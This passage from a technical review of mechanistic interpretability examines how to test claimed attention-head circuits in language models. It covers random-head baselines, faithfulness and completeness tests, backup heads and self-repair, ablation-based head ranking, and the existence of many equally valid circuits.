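| Chosen heads: copying loss minus arithmetic loss | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads: copying loss minus arithmetic loss | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, removing one of the chosen heads lowered the probability of the right word by about a third on average. None of the random sets had an effect this large. Huang calculated the p-value, which estimates how often a random set would do at least as well, from the number of sets k that matched the chosen heads among B draws:

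p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1) = (0 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001

The chosen heads clearly matter for copying, but much of their effect may come from disrupting the model in general. Removing them reduced performance on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the reduction on copying. The difference between the tasks, 0.139 nats, had a p-value of 0.078 when compared with random sets of heads, above the usual limit of 0.05. Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274, so there is no good evidence that these heads are specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test, with a p-value of 0.001.

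The heads' locations also suggest a general role. Four of the five are in GPT-2 small's first two layers, where a change affects nearly everything that follows. None is among the four induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the same model, even though induction heads continue repeated sequences.

The arithmetic task is a weak control, however. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so the test doesn't show whether the heads matter for other tasks the model can do. Tasks it does well would make a better comparison.

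### Three strict tests of published circuits

Wang and colleagues reported how far their circuit was from the full model, but it is hard to tell whether a gap is small without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with three statistical tests of claims about circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which is assumed to be true unless the data contradict it. Here the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not contradict it.

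| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of all prompts (between 40% and 60%) |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores on individual prompts are unrelated to the full model's scores |
| Minimality | Removing any connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing a randomly added one does, in over 90% of comparisons |

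Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two models compiled from code, whose circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text, small attention-only model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, small attention-only model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
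| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones. The greater-than circuit clearly contains parts it doesn't need, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful. They could do the same with about 20% of the connections in the circuit that names the recipient.

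None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The circuit for naming the recipient came closest, scoring higher than the full model on 24% of prompts, while the others did so on 3% to 10%. But the test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower than the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

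A circuit can also pass a test because the sample is too small or noisy to reject a false null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests also treat the circuit as fixed and do not account for uncertainty in how researchers found it.

### Small circuits against large random ones

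Shi and colleagues also designed two less strict tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. One compares the damage from removing each circuit. The other, called sufficiency, compares how faithful each circuit is when only that circuit is kept. Its null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits, so here a circuit passes if the null is rejected.

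The comparison used 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The two GPT-2 small circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the docstring and repeated-text circuits beat random circuits with 30%.

Outperforming random sets that contain 90% of the model's heads is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 26 particular heads out of 144, a random set of that size has only about a 5% chance of including them all. A small circuit can therefore outperform much larger random sets even if it is far from a perfect match to the model. The result does show that the circuit contains components that random sets can't easily replace.

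*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the sufficiency test to circuits found with a faster search method. The method splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then calculates how the deviation affects later heads and the answer. Researchers can then rank heads without ablating each one separately.

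| Task | Size of the circuit | Size of the random circuits it still beat |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 0.4% | About 60% |
| Greater-than | 5.5% | About 60% |
| Docstrings | 31.3% | Up to 80% |

The first circuit's size is a share of head-position pairs, and the other two are shares of heads. The circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits. The paper's abstract describes them as "80% more faithful" than random ones, which could be misread as meaning that their faithfulness was 80% higher. Hsu and colleagues repeated the sampling only ten times. If this means ten random circuits of each size, a circuit needed to beat only eight of them, and one that beat exactly eight could beat anywhere from about 44% to 97% of all random circuits of that size.

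### Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels

Comparing chosen heads with random ones is slightly unfair, because only the chosen heads came from a search. Testing on new prompts largely solves this problem. Another solution, which Li and colleagues used in 2026, is to repeat the entire search on data without the effect under study and see how good a result it finds.

They gave Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C and measured its preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 in a 200-letter sequence changed this preference, although neither word was a correct answer. They searched for up to twelve heads responsible for the change by ranking all the heads, testing the most promising ones individually, and then building up a set one head at a time.

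To test whether the result could be due to chance, Li and colleagues paired each sequence containing 50 Bs with one containing 150, and randomly swapped the labels "low" and "high" within pairs. They repeated the entire search 99 times, with different swaps each time. The real search scored 2.69 on a measure of how much of the change its heads explained. None of the 99 shuffled searches scored as high, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 repetitions.

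Li and colleagues could run this test only for sequences in random order. In the other three arrangements, such as all the Bs first, each number of Bs allowed only one sequence, so they had no different pairs to shuffle.

Rejecting this null shows that the search found heads connected to a real difference between the two kinds of sequence. Li and colleagues note that it does not prove that the mechanism is unique, that the result generalizes, or that they have correctly interpreted what the heads do.

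The test is also weak evidence that the search found the best heads. A set of heads can't score higher than the total change in the model's preference, and random swaps cancel most of that change, so no set could score close to 2.69 after the swaps. With the real labels, even a mediocre set might have beaten all 99 shuffled searches.

The layer-matched sets are better evidence about the choice of heads. For sequences in random order, zeroing about seven chosen heads removed 87% of the change in preference, compared with 7% for random heads from the same layers. But all the other heads were still running, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the change those seven could produce on their own.

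## Removing the heads instead: necessity, completeness and backups

Keeping a set of heads and removing the same set can give opposite results, even in a very simple model. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and combines them with a logical OR, so it succeeds as long as either one works. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails.

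| Experiment | What still runs | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | C₁ and C₂ | 3 |
| Keep only C₁ | C₁ | 3 |
| Remove C₁ | C₂ | 3 |
| Remove both | Neither | 0 |

Keeping only C₁ recovers 100% of the performance, and removing C₁ does not reduce performance, so neither test alone shows that the intact model contains two working circuits.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalize this example by treating a circuit as a combination of logic gates. Suppose that a component receives information from two others. It may need both of them (AND), need only one (OR), or add up what they contribute (ADDER). The smallest set that passes each test depends on the gate:

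| Gate | Smallest set that preserves performance when kept | Smallest set that does full damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both inputs | Either input |
| OR | Either input | Both inputs |
| ADDER | Both inputs | Both inputs |

A search for the smallest circuit that recovers performance therefore tends to leave out one side of every OR gate. Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the recipient-naming task. They labelled a connection AND if a search found it only by corrupting an ordinary run, and OR if a search found it only by restoring information to an altered run. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. This result is mainly a consistency check, because the labels came from how the model responded to changes in those connections.

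### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues wanted their explanation to include both C₁ and C₂ in a case like this. They therefore compared the circuit C with the full model M after removing the same heads, K, from both:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

F is the average logit difference, and C∖K means C without K. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every subset K of its heads. When K is empty, the score is the gap in F between the circuit and the model, which was 0.46 for the 26 heads. If a researcher proposes only C₁ in the example above, setting K = C₁ reveals that C₂ is missing. The circuit has no heads left, so its F is 0, but the model's F is still 3 because of C₂, which makes the incompleteness score 3.

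A circuit could pass this test by including far too many heads, so Wang and colleagues added a second criterion, minimality. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads for which this score is high:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

They misprint the formula in their main text but plot their results with this version. The set K matters because a backup can hide a head's contribution. If a circuit includes both C₁ and its backup C₂, removing part of C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is also removed. In GPT-2 small, for example, induction head 5.9 scores 4.07 − 3.33 = 0.74, or 21% of the full model's logit difference, when K consists of the two negative name movers.

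Testing completeness fully would mean trying every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues instead chose K in three ways: at random, by taking a whole class such as the name movers, and with a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (This 87% has nothing to do with the 87% that the circuit recovers.)

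The circuit therefore fails the criterion as Wang and colleagues define it. They could not explain the sets of heads that caused the largest gaps, and most of those sets mixed heads from several classes. The greedy result doesn't show how common such sets are, and a better search might find even larger gaps. The simpler 13-head circuit did just as badly under the greedy search, but random and class-based removals were enough to show that it was incomplete. The extra heads in the larger circuit made it respond more like the model to those ordinary removals, but not to the worst ones.

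To test minimality, Wang and colleagues found, for every head, a set K that gave the head a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is an easy test to pass, because 1% of the original 3.56 is less than 0.04 and they could choose K to make each head look important.

### How other heads replace the name movers

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though they contribute most directly to the right answer. The drop was small because other heads took over, including the eight that Wang and colleagues named backup name movers.

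In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, and two attend to both names equally and copy both. Of the other two, one mainly copies the giver's name from its first appearance, and the other seems to copy the subject of a clause, which in these sentences is also the giver.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed, using prompts where the intact logit difference averaged 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered it to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise limited the loss, the paper also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore prevents some of the damage, and a test that removes only the name movers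 greatly understates the name movers' importance.

### Self-repair in a larger model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper named the behaviour after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but other researchers usually call it self-repair.

One study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to measure each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with the same layer's output on other prompts and lets every later layer recompute.

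One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. In most layers and on most prompts, it was smaller. McGrath and colleagues found two reasons:

- **A later attention layer contributed more.** In one example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 added more to the answer than before.
- **Late MLPs suppressed the answer less.** These MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layers promoting that answer were missing.

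In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this 7-billion-parameter model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout could still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes damage a component, which favors networks that can cope with the loss, but did not test this. They ablated all the attention heads in a layer at once, so their results don't show whether individual heads have backups.

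Self-repair distorts any ranking based on removing one head at a time. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and later components restore 0.7 when it is gone, its removal score is 0.3, lower than the score of a head that adds only 0.4 but has no backup. A dormant backup scores close to zero because removing it changes nothing while the main head is working. Path patching to the output avoids this problem by holding all other heads at their stored outputs, which let Wang and colleagues find the name movers.

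### Removing a head and restoring it

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures how far these distortions go for each head in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared two experiments. In one, they ran an ordinary prompt and gave a single head its output from a three-name prompt. In the other, they ran the three-name prompt and gave the head its ordinary output, to see how much of the preference for the right name came back. The two results differ by an interaction term:

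removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

For name mover 9.9, this is:

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

Restoring head 9.9 brought back more of the preference than restoring any other head, but removing 9.9 had only the twelfth-largest effect. The negative interaction means the head makes less difference when the rest of the model has the information needed to find the name.

Early heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring a duplicate token, induction or previous token head in a three-name run has almost no effect, because the prompt contains no repeated name to detect and the heads that would use the signal are still processing the altered prompt. Only one of these nine heads ranked in the top 26 by restoration effect, while all nine did by removal effect. Neither experiment alone would identify the whole circuit, much as we would expect from the AND and OR gates.

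The interaction term disappears if the effects of the head and of the rest of the model are additive. This is often true of models compiled from code; Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can therefore work perfectly on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

Some of the eight backup heads may not really be backups. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same removal effect with and without the name movers, so they seem to contribute all the time. In contrast, after the name movers were removed, the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Because later components can also compensate for the loss of a backup, a head's own output may change even when its removal effect does not.

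Removing more heads can do less damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads at every position lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit was intact, removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was gone, those heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, so removing them raised the logit difference by 1.08. A large loss after removing a circuit therefore reflects both what the circuit contributed and what the remaining heads do without it.

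### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the change in a head's importance to search for backups. The researcher supplies a set S of main heads, such as the name movers, and scores every other head u:

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

The effect here is how much the model's predictions change over its whole vocabulary. A dormant backup has a high score because it matters only after S is removed. A head that matters equally with and without S scores about zero, as does an irrelevant head. This comparison is necessary because, as the paper proves with a constructed example, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in every measurement of the intact model.

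This method identified the eight listed backups almost perfectly, scoring 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665. A control experiment used 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to be at similar depths to the name movers and to do similar damage when removed. With these sets, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, rather than to any disturbance of that size.

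The paper then tests whether adding the new heads makes a circuit more complete. It removes the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then compares how much the logit difference changes in each.

| Heads in the circuit | Gap between the two changes |
|---|---|
| Circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With the eight listed backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads of highest growth | 0.24 |
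| With eight heads that have large effects once the name movers are gone | 0.18 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |

The heads with the highest growth close about half of the gap. Choosing heads with large effects closes more of it, but those heads are worse candidates for backups because removing them along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much. A small gap can therefore come from adding generally important heads. This test also uses only one choice of K, whereas the original criterion covers every subset.

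The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 test cases involving four kinds of heads, the growth score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to circuits for repeated text worked better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also requires the researcher to know the main heads in advance.

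### Holding later heads fixed

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues look for a way to account for backups without knowing the main heads. They start from a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

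The corresponding experiment replaces the outputs of some heads with their outputs on an altered prompt, while holding some later heads at their outputs from the ordinary run. The held heads cannot compensate. All other components recompute as usual:

effect = Y(ordinary run) − Y(chosen heads replaced, held heads fixed)

Y is the logit difference. Since researchers rarely know which heads to hold, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average this effect over many sets of replaced and held heads. Researchers can expose the joint effect of a main head and its backup by replacing both, or by replacing only the main head while holding the backup.

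This reverses the ranking of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small:

| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored alone, with no heads held fixed | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over sets and held heads | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Scored alone, the backups look about five times as important as the name movers, because other heads compensate when the name movers are missing. Once the score accounts for interactions, the name movers score higher. Both rows are valid, but they measure different things. The name movers' score of 0.14 describes how much performance falls when they are removed and other heads can compensate, which matters to someone who wants to disable a behaviour. Their score of 1.16 is a better guide to what they contribute before any compensation.

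### Kill and net

Vaidyanathan and colleagues score the removal of a circuit with a measure they call kill:

kill = ( m(M) − m(M∖C) ) ÷ ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m(M) and m(∅) are defined as in the normalised recovery score, and m(M∖C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit's heads replaced. No heads are held fixed, so the rest of the model can compensate for the replaced heads. A kill score of 0 means removing the circuit did no damage, and a score of 1 means it did as much damage as replacing all the heads. The score can exceed 1, and it would be 4.75 ÷ 3.68, or 1.29, in the experiment where replacing the 26 heads did more damage than replacing all 144.

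A high kill score doesn't show that the heads are specific to the task. Removing heads that the model needs for every sentence would also destroy its ability to name the recipient. The net score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

For example, suppose that removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 on four others. The formula counts the negative score as zero, so that improving one task cannot cancel damage to another. The average damage to the other four tasks is 0.15, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. If removing the circuit damaged every task equally, the net score would be zero.

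### JuntaLearner

Scoring every possible set of heads would take far too long, so JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, learns which sets to try:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, replace each set's outputs with those from altered prompts, and measure how much the logit difference falls. Some later heads may be held fixed.
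3. Adjust the numbers to favour heads in the sets that did the most damage.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the standard sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
5. Rank the heads by how consistently the adjustments favoured them during training.

Removing large sets of heads can reveal a main head and its backup together. Removing smaller sets then helps separate the important heads from those that were only drawn in the same set.

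Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared head rankings on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They summarized recovery, kill and net with their recognition score, which gives small circuits extra weight. The table shows averages over the fifteen combinations of task and model. In it, the other attribution methods rank heads by signed effect.

| Method | Recovery | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
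|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The first row overstates JuntaLearner's advantage because Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried at least 24 settings for each combination and chose the best one separately for each score. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is almost tied with exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions between them. Its clearest advantages are on Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored higher than the other methods on all three measures and trained in at most a quarter of the time exact patching took.

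Holding later heads fixed contributed less to these results than the reversal in GPT-2 small might suggest. Fixing all eligible later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen, it improved the net score but lowered recovery and kill. None of the three standard settings holds any heads fixed. Training on shrinking sets improved every score on all three models compared with training on one head at a time, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing heads together.

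### Why recovery and removal favour different heads

Matryoshka Attribution learns by replacing everything outside a circuit, while JuntaLearner learns by replacing the circuit itself. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher recovery score in 8 of the 15 combinations. JuntaLearner, with one setting per model, had the higher kill score in 12 and the higher net score in 13.

Backups are one reason for the difference. If either of two heads can supply the answer, a method that selects heads for recovery can leave one out, but a method that selects them for damage has to include both or something they both depend on. In GPT-2 small, the name movers rely on four S-inhibition heads to steer them toward the right name. Removing those four could therefore do great damage even with the name-copying heads intact. Keeping only those four would recover little, because nothing would copy the name to the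 output.

Removing heads can also lower performance on a task by damaging components that other tasks share. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best kill scores on four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to select the same heads for different tasks, with an average overlap of 28% between the top-ranked heads for two tasks, compared with 12% for exact patching.

The two aims still overlap a lot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also trained JuntaLearner with an objective that rewarded both the damage from removing a set and the performance regained by restoring it. This did no better than rewarding damage alone, even on the recovery score. Many heads are evidently useful for both aims, and the heads chosen for each aim differ among the rest.

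### Small sets of neurons that restore a prediction

Keep and removal tests can also disagree about MLP neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each MLP, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons can pass on a signal at any position. This encourages neurons to specialize and makes them easier to interpret.

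For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could preserve this prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons kept 96% of the probability. Setting only those eleven to zero left 20% of it, whereas zeroing eleven random neurons had almost no effect.

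They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In all but one of the 16 cases, a set of at most 50 neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability, and the median set had 12. The removal results varied much more:

| Next word | Neurons needed to recover 95% | Probability left after removing them | Neurons removed to leave 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| mirror | 3 | 90% | More than 50 |
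| read | 10 | 60% | More than 50 |
| table | 19 | 1% | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 1% | 3 |

The percentages are shares of the intact model's probability for that word. Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet removing them has little effect. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways, as in the OR example. "Table" and "cry" are closer to an AND, because removing three or four neurons ruins the prediction, but preserving it takes 15 or more.

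Removing the set left more than 30% of the probability in 6 of the 15 cases where the set had reached 95% recovery, and the median was 15%. This kind of redundancy is therefore common in this model but not universal. The small sets also depend on attention heads that Korznikov and colleagues left running. They searched for and scored each set on the same single prompt, so a set that produces "mirror" in this sentence may not do so in another.

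## What recovery shows about where a behaviour is located

When a few heads recover most of a model's performance, concluding that the behaviour is located in those heads involves five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond a high score |
|---|---|
| These heads are enough under this ablation | A similar score on new prompts, and much lower scores for random sets of heads |
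| The intact model relies on them | Damage when they are removed, allowing for backups, and signs that they do the same thing in the intact model as in the circuit |
| They are specific to the task | Much less damage to other tasks that the model does well |
| They are the only such set | Repeated searches that keep finding the same heads, and no working alternative |
| They compute what the proposed account says | Correct predictions for prompts on which rival accounts disagree, and the expected effects when experimenters alter intermediate signals |

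The recovery score directly supports only the claim that the heads are enough to produce the behaviour, usually together with every MLP. Other claims about the heads can fail separately. For example, a model may rely on two interchangeable circuits, so neither is the only one that works. Researchers can also find the right heads but misunderstand what they compute.

### When errors cancel

A keep test measures the combined effect of everything the experimenter removed, so it can miss large effects that offset one another. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and two heads outside it contribute 5 and −5. Removing both heads leaves the difference at 3, so the test doesn't detect either head's effect.

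| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Both outside heads | 3 |
| Only the head that contributes 5 | −2 |
| Only the head that contributes −5 | 8 |

The circuit recovers 100% of the score even though it omits two heads that each affect the answer more than the circuit does, because their effects cancel. On prompts where they don't cancel exactly, the circuit and the model will differ. Milder versions of this problem appeared in the 13-head circuit for naming the recipient and in Llama-7B's circuit for objects in boxes. A search that adjusts thousands of choices to raise the score has many more chances to find errors that cancel.

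*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post, examines this risk in models designed to be easy to interpret. It builds on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model separately for each task and found small circuits whose parts often matched recognizable concepts.

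The post largely reproduces that result in two-layer models trained on simple stories. A node here is a single number inside the model, such as one neuron's activation or one entry in a head's value vector. The pruning method learns which nodes to keep for a task and sets the others to zero. For instance, about ten nodes were enough to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she".

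The experimenter then replaced the pronouns with an arbitrary rule, under which "is" follows a male name and "when" follows a female one. A model would not learn this rule from ordinary stories, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The model represents whether a name is male or female, and pruning connected that information to the two words. The high score therefore shows that parts of the model can produce the behaviour when the rest is missing, but not that the intact model produces it.

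The circuit for the arbitrary rule needed about three times as many nodes as the circuit for the real one, so circuit size was still somewhat informative. As a control, researchers could run the same search on a meaningless version of their task and compare the circuit sizes.

### Parts that change jobs

The post also compares nodes before and after pruning. In the intact model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned pronoun circuit, that head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A researcher who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the intact model finds the name.

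In a circuit for a simplified version of the recipient task, one node's activation at the end of the sentence indicates the gender of the first name. In the intact model, the node's activation at that position doesn't depend on the first name, so the node can't play the role in the model that it appears to play in the circuit.

That task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The pruning data always contained one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer:

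- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules give different results on sentences with two names of the same gender. On these, one intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it was mostly not following the second rule. The experimenter pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original data. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences, which shows that they had reproduced the model's original answers with a rule the model mostly wasn't using.

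Rescaling may contribute to these failures. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the model then enlarges what is left before computing the logits. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can therefore have a much stronger effect than they do in the intact model. With the scaling factors fixed at their values in the intact model, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same performance. Circuits found this way generalized better in one model but worse in another.

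### Removing only some of the other parts

A commenter on the post reported similar problems in other pruned models and attributed them to errors that cancel out. The proposed remedy is to keep the chosen nodes and remove random subsets of the others, instead of always removing all of them. If a circuit accounts for the behaviour, its score should stay about the same whichever parts outside it are missing. In the invented example, removing only one of the two outside heads exposes the problem.

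A stricter version searches for the subset whose removal does the most harm. The commenter warns that this search can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts, and so requires it to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts. The test complements Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes parts of the circuit itself. Researchers can run either test without knowing in advance which errors cancel.

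Another commenter, apparently one of the sparse models' developers, called the evidence that nodes change roles "very crisp" and disputed only a side result. In the post, replacing pruned nodes' activations with zeros usually produced smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, whereas the commenter's team had generally found the opposite. The post attributes the problem to the pruning method and doesn't reject sparse training. It adds that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes.

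These experiments give less reason to doubt circuits made of whole heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues traced their effects individually instead of tuning the set to maximize a score. The concern applies more to methods that learn a mask over heads, because they adjust the whole set to improve the result.

### Heads that serve several tasks

A head can be essential to a task without being specific to it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for naming a recipient and for naming an object's colour shared about 78% of their heads. A high recovery score on either task would not reveal this overlap.

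The same component may also do different jobs on different inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives this as a reason to study individual weights across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. A description such as "this head copies names" may be accurate for the test prompts but cover only a small part of what the head does.

### Many perfect circuits in a tiny network

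Ideally, researchers would check whether a circuit is unique by testing every alternative. This is impossible in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did it in a tiny network without attention heads in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

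Researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. For example, XOR can mean "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, or 45,543 in total.

Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match their steps to neurons. In every match, altering a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the answer as altering the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms had such matches, so even this demanding test could not show which one the network used.

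The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate how different the explanations are because they include every subnetwork that works, not just the smallest ones. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a few unnecessary connections. Whatever the exact number, a perfect score wasn't enough to identify a single circuit, or a single algorithm for a circuit that achieved it.

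### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models, using their task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They ran three searches for each of five word-frequency conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed considerably, especially in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections if they came from the same condition, and 36.6% if they came from different conditions. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and word frequency added little.

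Connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit could not copy any words by themselves. Adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy on words from the other conditions as well as their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain was 76 percentage points on words from their own condition and 73 points on words from the others.

Together, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smaller set found in all five mostly failed in Pythia-1.4b. Different searches evidently found different connections that complete the same mechanism.

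In a separate experiment that didn't depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a second prompt with words from a different frequency range. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target word at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used words from the same range.

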